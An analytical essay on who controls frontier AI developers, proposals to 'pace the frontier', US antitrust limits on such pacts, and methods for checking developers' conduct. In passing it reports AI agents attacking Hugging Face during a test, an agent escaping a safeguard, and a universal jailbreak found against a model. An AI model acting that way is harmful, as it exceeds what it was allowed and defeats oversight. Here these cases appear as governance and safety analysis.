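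The directors had every formal power they needed, and they appointed a new chief executive twice that weekend, but they could not make anyone work for the person they chose. Microsoft had the computers and was ready to hire the staff, so it could have rebuilt much of the company itself. If the directors had refused to give way, they might have kept control of a company with hardly any staff.

The crisis shows that staff and a supplier of computing power can defeat a board, but not that they would do so over a well-justified safety decision. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for the new board, concluded that the dismissal stemmed from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The old board also explained very little in public, and employees might have reacted differently if the directors had been able to point to a dangerous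 model and a failed test.

### OpenAI as a public benefit corporation

OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It removed the cap on profits and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while staff and other investors held the rest.

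The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them, so its power does not depend on the size of its stake. A safety committee at the foundation can stop a model's release, and on safety and security questions the corporation's directors must consider the mission without regard to shareholders' returns. At the start, though, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so the foundation was unlikely to overrule the board.

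Being a public benefit corporation mostly protects a company's directors from its shareholders. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis explained this using Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. But the status does little to force directors to serve the public, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and a benefit to humanity is much harder to measure than a profit.

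The terms of the 2025 agreement can also change. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should the structure make it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation. Two elected state officials therefore have a say in amending the agreement. This safeguard is unusual, and it depends a good deal on who holds those offices.

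### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets it elect one of five directors at first, rising to a majority later (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

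When OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it could not. At that time the trust elected only a small part of Anthropic's board. It now elects four of the seven directors, a majority that could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, since boards normally have that power.

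Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Before the sale, the company divided its shares into five classes, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for investors, sets out:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the votes on general matters, shared among all holders |
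| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of three directors |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No votes, unless the law requires one |

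Only classes A and N carry a right to a share of the company's value, so the founders' control depends little on how much they own. Dario Amodei holds only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and issuing new shares cannot dilute the 50.1%.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and in most cases a majority decides, so any four of the seven can outvote all the public shareholders. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes, which leaves the decision to investors (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If the number of founders falls below three for 90 days in a row, a wind-down begins, after which they lose the share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes a wind-down of 450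 days, which makes the whole process about a year and a half long. Class A holders then elect the three directors the founders used to choose, and the whole board moves to staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against takeovers.

The trust's share has no expiry date. In late October the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in his newsletter issue *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trustees looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The difference matters because the trustees may have to choose directors who can judge whether a technical warning justifies an expensive delay.

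People have argued for years about who can overrule Anthropic's trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from before the listing, pointed out that Anthropic had not published the details and that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. Anthropic had described a failsafe that let large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (October 2026), the pseudonymous writer loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

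Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, insiders have the final say at Anthropic. They know the technology far better than outside investors do, and many joined because of the mission. But their personal wealth depends on the company's success, and the founders also run the business that the trust is supposed to oversee.

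Karnofsky feared that a company that shut out its shareholders would struggle to raise money. Anthropic told buyers that their votes would generally not affect the outcome of any matter, but it still raised $81.3 billion in the largest listing on record (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Investors will evidently accept very little control over a company that is growing fast enough, but they might not accept it if a safety decision had stopped the company's growth.

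### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta through shares that carry extra votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. He can elect every director. The board can formally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace the board.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a status similar to Anthropic's, but the company had dropped it by May 2024. xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Musk also has special voting shares. At both companies, safety ultimately depends on what one person thinks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with Anthropic, where the chief executive needs at least three of his co-founders to agree before he can use the 50.1%.

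The one safety advantage of founder control is that investors cannot force the founder to hurry. Founder control does not seem to hurt investors on average. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose figures Lichtenberg reports, found that technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But founder control also protects a founder who ignores good advice. Shareholder activists at Meta tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and Meta resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

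### A six-month delay under each structure

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January. The board is worried by the test results and votes to delay the model's release until 1 July. Investors expect to lose billions of dollars in sales and want the decision reversed.

| Structure | Who can replace the directors behind the delay | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Days if the charter allows votes in writing, otherwise up to a year or more |
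| OpenAI from 2015 | Only the board itself | Immediately, if a majority changes its mind |
| OpenAI from 2019 | On paper, only the board itself | Five days in practice, in November 2023 |
| OpenAI from 2025 | The foundation's board | Days |
| Anthropic since its listing | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | Days for the trust's four |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Days |

In an ordinary company, the investors would have to replace the directors, because Delaware judges rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith. Where the charter lets shareholders vote in writing, a majority can replace them within days. Otherwise, investors may have to wait for the next annual meeting, and a Delaware court can order one only after 13 months have passed since the last. If a third of the directors stand for election each year, investors need two meetings to win a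 majority. At many listed companies, the six-month delay would be over before investors could vote to end it.

OpenAI in its original form had no investors to object if the directors held back a model. Donors could stop giving, and an attorney general could sue if directors misused charitable assets, but holding back a model is not misuse. The law protected the directors just as firmly in the later capped-profit company. Investors' real power there was to encourage the chief executive and staff to leave for a company with enough computers, as they did in 2023.

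Under OpenAI's present rules, the foundation could dismiss the corporation's directors if it disagreed with them, though it probably would not, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. If the corporation's board gave in to investors in March and voted to release the model, the foundation's safety committee could still stop the release. Investors would then have to persuade the foundation or threaten to withhold the next round of funding.

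At Anthropic, the four directors elected by the trust could impose the delay even if both Amodeis and the remaining director voted against it. The founders could replace the other three directors but not those four, and public shareholders could not replace any directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus also gives the board legal cover by warning that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

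A trust that is slow to fill a vacant board seat can lose its majority without any rule change. According to loops, one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026, and the rules then let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. If the trust's three remaining directors had voted for the delay and the three others against it, he would have decided.

The other threat to the delay would come from Anthropic's founders and employees. If Mowshowitz is right that they can jointly overrule the trust, they would have a formal way to reverse a board decision, which Altman and OpenAI's staff did by threatening to leave. Employees would have a strong financial reason to join in. Most existing shareholders cannot sell most of their stock for up to 180 days after the listing, so a delay announced in that period could shrink their wealth before they could sell. But Anthropic's staff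 may care enough about safety to side with the board, though nobody has tested this.

At Meta, the delay depends on Zuckerberg. Investors can do nothing if he supports it, and he can replace the board within days if he opposes it. The directors' vote matters only if he is undecided.

Investors' votes are a minor threat in most of these structures, but a developer's need for money is a more serious one. Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. At the end of September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover payments at that rate for almost two years, and it would keep earning revenue from its older models during the delay. It could therefore afford to wait six months. A developer with less cash might need new investment before July, and the investors could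 then set conditions, whatever the charter said about their votes.

Computing power is harder to secure. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also supply its computing, which puts them in much the same position as Microsoft had with OpenAI in 2023. A developer that wanted its board's decisions to hold could ask suppliers to promise in advance not to cut off computing or recruit its staff during a safety delay. It could also structure staff pay so that a delay didn't leave them worse off. Changes like these would probably protect a delay better than another class of shares.

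### Whether one developer can influence its rivals

Even if the delay lasts until July, competitors can keep building during those six months. Good control rights let a board give up revenue for safety, but they don't constrain other companies. Anthropic has the most elaborate safeguards of any developer discussed here, but as Mowshowitz reads its filing, the company still tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. He also concluded that Anthropic would unilaterally accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access), but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The training delay Anthropic announced a month later went somewhat further than he expected.

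Amodei's reply to this problem is the "Race to the Top", and the best evidence for it is the spread of written safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with tests that would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, because the British government had asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Publishing a policy is also fairly easy, and Anthropic has since removed the most demanding promise in its own, the pledge to pause.

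The evidence that developers copy Anthropic's company structure is weaker. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation four years after Anthropic, but it did so under pressure from two attorneys general, and xAI dropped its public benefit status. Anthropic has also copied others. When its founders needed to raise money from the public, they adopted a version of the special voting shares that Zuckerberg and Musk already had. Anthropic's six-week delay is a harder test of whether rivals will follow its example, because matching it would mean giving up time and sales.

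## Letting competing developers agree on pace

While Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, its rivals could keep training theirs. If the leading developers all waited the same six weeks, none would lose ground to the others, and they could probably wait longer. They would first have to decide what to limit. Their agreement might also break the law in the United States, where competitors may not normally agree to hold back their products.

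### What an agreement could limit

IFP, an American innovation policy think tank, called the term "pacing" vague and noted that it could cover many measures. Developers could limit the computing power they use for training, their use of AI in research, their internal use of new models, or when they release models.

Training compute is fairly easy to count because it depends on expensive chips in large data centres. But developers also make progress by finding better methods. Suppose they quadruple the compute in their largest training runs every year, while better methods triple what each unit of compute achieves. Together, these produce a twelvefold gain each year, or about 3.6 doublings. If an agreement freezes compute, only the threefold gain from methods remains, or about 1.6 doublings, so progress falls to 44% of its former speed. But if AI assistance then raises the yearly gain from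 methods to ninefold, progress returns to about 3.2 doublings a year, close to the original rate. A compute cap alone is therefore least effective against recursive self-improvement, the danger its supporters worry about most.

A limit on automated research deals with that danger directly. One version is a waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to help build the next one. Researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets the developer back 30 days, and a 14-day wait less than five. The setback grows as self-improvement gets stronger. If the new model would triple the speed of research, the 90-day wait sets the developer back 60 days. Häggström's total of 84 days is an upper bound because he assumed no progress during the wait.

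Deciding what counts as automated research is difficult. Amodei describes a spectrum, from using AI to write data-filtering code to having a model build its successor with no human involvement. A developer could relabel much of the work in between.

Limits on internal use would keep a new model away from most staff until it had passed certain checks. This would reduce the damage an unsafe model could do inside the company, but would also slow research that relied on the model. However, a developer has to run a model to test it, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an agreement that exempted testing would not have prevented that attack.

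Release dates are the easiest to check because everyone can see when a product goes on sale, but delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow development. The developer can keep using the model internally to build the next one while customers and outside researchers wait.

An agreement could also tie limits to what a model can do. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass set alignment checks before its developer could continue. Such limits would not restrict harmless models, but they depend on tests that reveal dangerous abilities early enough.

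Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that any intervention target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It also favours moving resources from the riskiest research towards making automation safer and spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. A limit on automated research fits these aims best, while a joint release date fits them worst because it withholds finished products without restricting the risky research.

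### The staff letter and Amodei's September essay

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. IFP summarises the letter as arguing that automating AI research would pose serious risks and that building the option to slow down is a good way to address them. IFP found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but thought that the resulting acceleration and its risks were less well understood. It supported preparing for a slowdown but warned against undertaking one lightly.

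The letter did not commit its signatories to a particular speed. Dean Ball, who signed it, said that he and most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". He evidently expects progress to accelerate a great deal if nobody intervenes. On his reading, developers could honour the letter and still move faster than they did in July. Zvi quotes Ball in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, along with another commenter who liked the idea of a speed limit but did not know how to measure or impose one.

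Amodei turned the idea into a plan on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now considered models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believed that an extra year or two of alignment work before they reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

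His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can verify what it does.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

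Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. For the second, Amodei thought regulation would work best because it would also bind developers unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards in parallel, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and suggested that the government mediate, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

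### How the other chief executives replied

Sam Altman answered the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman's one specific promise concerned inspection rather than speed, and Musk made no promises.

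In *AI*, an issue of his technology newsletter, Parekh (2026) also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who agreed within hours, consistent with what Hassabis had said in January about a pause. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips developers train on, disagreed with Amodei. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

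Zuckerberg's position matters because a pact without Meta would leave a rich competitor free to race. The replies do not show whether the others were ready to accept a limit, because it is easier to agree that everyone should slow down when no one has proposed by how much.

### The November sequel

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei put most of his effort into proposals for legislation. If a law sets the pace, each developer just has to obey it, and competitors do not need to negotiate with each other. He proposed five principles:

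- Developers would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block both releases and internal training.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside each developer.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would make a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days compulsory, and an agency could make it much longer.
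- Capability thresholds would block training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield developers from lawsuits over harm. Zvi strongly agreed on both points. He was less confident about the first two principles, because a developer that wanted to evade them might be able to write an acceptable risk report, and tests may have no practical consequences.

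Anthropic also took some of these steps alone, though Amodei described them as experiments, not permanent commitments. Besides the 14-day wait and the training delay, the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

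Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei said the setbacks to internal and commercial launches had caused "costly delays". But the company had kept updating its top models in the months before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so it had newer products to sell during the pause.

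Häggström wants Anthropic to go much further without waiting for a law or a pact. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he sees great benefits in AI, and he believes that developers can build it safely. If every country joined a pause, only the first reason would disappear. Zvi therefore asked him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Negotiators would need to know his answer because it determines whether a pacing agreement could ever include a complete stop.

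### How antitrust law treats a pacing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not apply to a company acting alone, so Anthropic or OpenAI can independently delay its own model for as long as it likes. The legal problem begins when one company slows down because another has agreed to do the same.

A court would then ask what kind of agreement it was. Courts condemn some kinds "per se", without examining their effects. These include price fixing and naked output restrictions, which are agreements between competitors solely to limit what they produce. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight consider the choice between these two approaches decisive. A pact to slow capability development looks like an output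 restriction, whereas a joint safety research programme in which each company sets its own timetable looks like a legitimate collaboration.

Precedent suggests that courts may not make allowances for safety when competitors agree to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding because it feared that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the ban, holding that even under the rule of reason, competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants had jointly refused new cases until their fees rose. The Court held the boycott illegal per se, although better pay might well have improved their clients' defence.

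Supporters of pacing believe that competition makes developers careless. This is close to the engineers' argument, and it is the kind of claim the Court refused to consider.

The Justice Department can prosecute companies and executives for an illegal pact. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and can collect the whole sum from any one defendant. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a pact makes their subscriptions worth 10% less for three months. They would lose $60 million and could recover $180 million.

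The National Cooperative Research and Production Act softened these rules for some joint work. Congress passed it in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that develop standards in 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the participants also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, which would be $60 million in the example.

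The Act would protect a shared safety laboratory, but probably not a pacing agreement. Its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. A promise not to use AI to build better AI is meant to restrict such research. The Act also protects standards organisations, but not the companies that take part in them.

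A company can also request a business review, in which it describes a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and asks whether the department would challenge it. In a favourable letter, the department states that it has no present intention to sue. The answer can come quickly. During the 2020 pandemic, the federal antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent health-related requests within seven days. But the department can change its mind, and the letter does not bind states or private plaintiffs. Courts may still find agency guidance persuasive, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a website for law firms' articles.

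None of this protects developers from competition law abroad. The European Union's competition rules explicitly forbid agreements that limit technical development, with an exception for some that benefit consumers. An American waiver would not settle whether an agreement on pace qualifies for that exception.

### The Buist lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development and so reducing the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide.

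According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the July letter and say the other three chief executives confirmed their agreement on 12 September.

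The plaintiffs do not claim that AI is safe. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. They give up little by accepting this, because the Supreme Court has long protected competitors who lobby together for a law, even one that would harm their rivals.

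The suit is weakest on whether there was an agreement. Altman and Musk agreed with an opinion, and a court may not treat that as a promise to restrict output. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to plead facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. They would also have to show what subscribers lost, even though OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models that autumn. Their better evidence is that the companies discussed coordination and its legal risks in the same week.

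The press coverage of 19 and 20 September describes only the filing. At that point no judge had ruled on the claims or approved the class of subscribers. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a good reason to keep their clients out of any discussion of pace.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Current and former antitrust officials have mostly opposed a special exemption for AI. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate work on safety and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, his predecessor, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and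 Rao (2026) go further and call the developers' request a ruse.

Woodward alluded to a 2014 precedent, in which the two antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. The Justice Department was reportedly considering similar guidance for AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom rejected a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, published their answers without names or numbers, so the size of the majority is unclear.

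Supporters of an exemption can reply that most of these assurances concern safety work. Developers can already exchange information about attacks, but the 2014 statement does not settle the harder question of whether they can agree to train more slowly. Officials also cannot promise that private plaintiffs will not sue, as Buist demonstrates, so a developer that relied on Woodward's invitation could still face a claim for triple damages.

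Opponents reasonably reply that if competition over speed is dangerous, the government can limit speed directly, and companies need no antitrust exemption to obey a regulation. Amodei objected that passing laws takes time, but a statutory exemption would also need an act of Congress. His objection justifies prompt guidance in the meantime, but not a permanent exemption in place of regulation.

Others suspect that an agreement on pace would be a cartel. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use them to keep out competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that developers spend enormous sums on training because they fear that rivals will overtake them, and that if they all slow down together, they can spend less without losing customers.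 It adds that new rules would burden start-ups more than large companies, and could restrict the free, open models that compete with Claude and ChatGPT.

The magazine compares the plan with the railway cartels, which wanted every company to publish its rates so that none could secretly offer discounts. The comparison is a good one because cartels and pacing agreements both collapse without a way to detect cheating. In the earlier example of two developers, mutual pacing raised the value of the outcome to each from 5 to 8, but those numbers do not show whether the gain came from a safer world or from a smaller computing bill.

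Amodei's defenders can point out that his proposed rules would exempt companies well behind the frontier. A leader that slows down also gives its followers time to catch up, which is a poor way to protect its lead. This defence is weaker if the limits also bind any follower that gets close. The American Conservative considers the Great Depression plan of Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for government-backed trade associations to be a cartel, even though it exempted small firms.

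The cartel objection is a strong reason to keep developers from setting the limits themselves or deciding when they end, but it does not show that pacing is unnecessary. A regulator could also require developers to spend the money they save by slowing down on safety work, which would remove much of the financial temptation. Donald Trump's administration seemed unlikely to provide either safeguard that September, since the president had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

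### Four clauses and how to make them lawful

Suppose four frontier developers draft an agreement to exchange data about safety incidents, run a common test before each release, cap the compute in any training run, and release their next models on the same day. The table sorts these clauses by their approximate risk under US law.

| Clause | Legal risk | A structure that could make it lawful |
|---|---|---|
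| Share incident data | Low | An independent body collects technical reports and removes business plans |
| Run a common test before release | Moderate | An open standards body writes the test, and each developer decides alone what to do with the result |
| Cap training compute | High | A statute or regulator sets the cap |
| Release on a joint date | Very high | A regulator sets a minimum review period for each model separately |

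The first clause resembles the sharing of cyber threat information that the agencies approved in 2014. A useful report would explain how an agent escaped and which safeguard failed, without mentioning the model's launch date, its cost or the customers waiting for it. The developers should also let smaller companies take part, because a rival without the warnings would be at a disadvantage.

A common test can improve products and help customers compare them, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. Because the developers could write a test that only their own models pass, independent experts should have the deciding votes. If the developers also promise not to release a model that fails, the agreement becomes a joint restriction on output and its legal risk rises sharply. A law requiring models to pass before release would have the same effect on safety without any agreement between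 competitors.

An agreement to cap compute directly limits how much competitors can invest in a better product, even if they make the agreement through a trade association. A regulator could impose the same cap without exposing developers to antitrust risk, because each developer would be obeying the law.

The Defense Production Act may offer developers another legal way to agree on pace. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies that help to provide for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Nobody has used it to slow an industry down, and a court might decide that the Act does not cover such an agreement.

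The joint release date has an unfortunate precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers over what they had presented as cooperative research on pollution controls. It accused them of agreeing not to compete in developing the equipment and of delaying its installation until dates they had chosen together. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. A regulator could instead require, say, 60 days of review for each model. Two models submitted in March and April would then come out in different months, and the companies would have no reason to discuss dates. Since a shared date also does little to slow dangerous research, the developers would lose almost nothing by deleting the clause.

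### What developers had tried before

Developers already have a body that could carry out the first clause. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry nonprofit for safety research and common practices, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum has not set a common pace and has no legal power to punish a member. It could therefore help if each developer would prefer to keep to a shared pace as long as the others did (an assurance game), but would achieve little if each would gain by breaking it whatever the others did (a prisoner's dilemma).

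OpenAI had made a more radical promise in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

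OpenAI's clause would address the race at its most dangerous point, because the company in second place would have no reason to cut corners to catch up. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to finishing. Two developers a few months apart can each believe they will finish first, and then neither has to help the other. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause.

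OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it also raises an antitrust problem. OpenAI could leave the market on its own, but its charter called for agreements with the project it assisted, and an agreement between two leading competitors that one will stop competing is close to what the Sherman Act forbids most strictly. The two developers could merge instead, but the government can challenge a merger too.

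## Checking what developers actually do

A developer may gain by secretly going faster than the pace set by law or by agreement with other developers. As the example of the two developers showed, a penalty doesn't deter a breach that nobody can detect.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model for research. To check that it does, an outsider would need to know when training ended, who used the model over the next two weeks, and what they used it for. This information is in the company's internal records, and customers cannot work it out from using the finished product.

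The four main ways of checking a developer differ mostly in how close the checker gets to those records.

| Method | Who checks | When | What the checker sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The developer's own staff | When the company chooses or a law requires | Potentially everything, but the public sees only the report | Whatever the company leaves out or has not noticed |
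| Testing a finished model | A government institute or private evaluator | Usually shortly before release | The model's answers and actions | Training, internal use and most unreleased models |
| Periodic audit | An outside auditor | Typically once a year | Records, procedures and staff, within an agreed scope | Anything that leaves no record, and recent events until the next audit |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | Continuously, or for an agreed period | Internal models, training data, logs and staff | Whatever the developer puts off limits |

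### Self-reports and tests of finished models

Self-reporting is the cheapest method, and some of it is already compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Some risk reports have embarrassed the developers that wrote them. But Zvi doubts that a law could specify a report that a determined developer couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the Californian law and kept its own policy alongside it.

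Even an honest report can be wrong. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing, and partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. An honest report will also leave out problems the company has not noticed. OpenAI, for example, was slow to notice its part in the Hugging Face attack.

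Outside testers give a model dangerous tasks and try to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the purpose is to confirm a developer's safety claims or add evidence to them. Testers often get too little time with the right version. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began as a team, tested GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes the caveat that ARC would need to experiment on the final version, and train it further itself, before anyone could reliably judge the risks.

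The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem with GPT-5.5 in 2026. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards for almost any request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the jailbreak, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that this left the public with only OpenAI's assurance.

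More time would solve that problem, but testing a finished model still reveals little about how the company trained it or used it beforehand. Even a perfect test could not detect a breach of the 14-day promise. Testers may also never see a model that a company keeps for itself, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Periodic audits

An auditor works from records and interviews. To check the 14-day promise, it could compare the date training ended with logs of who used the model afterwards, provided the company had kept and handed over all the logs.

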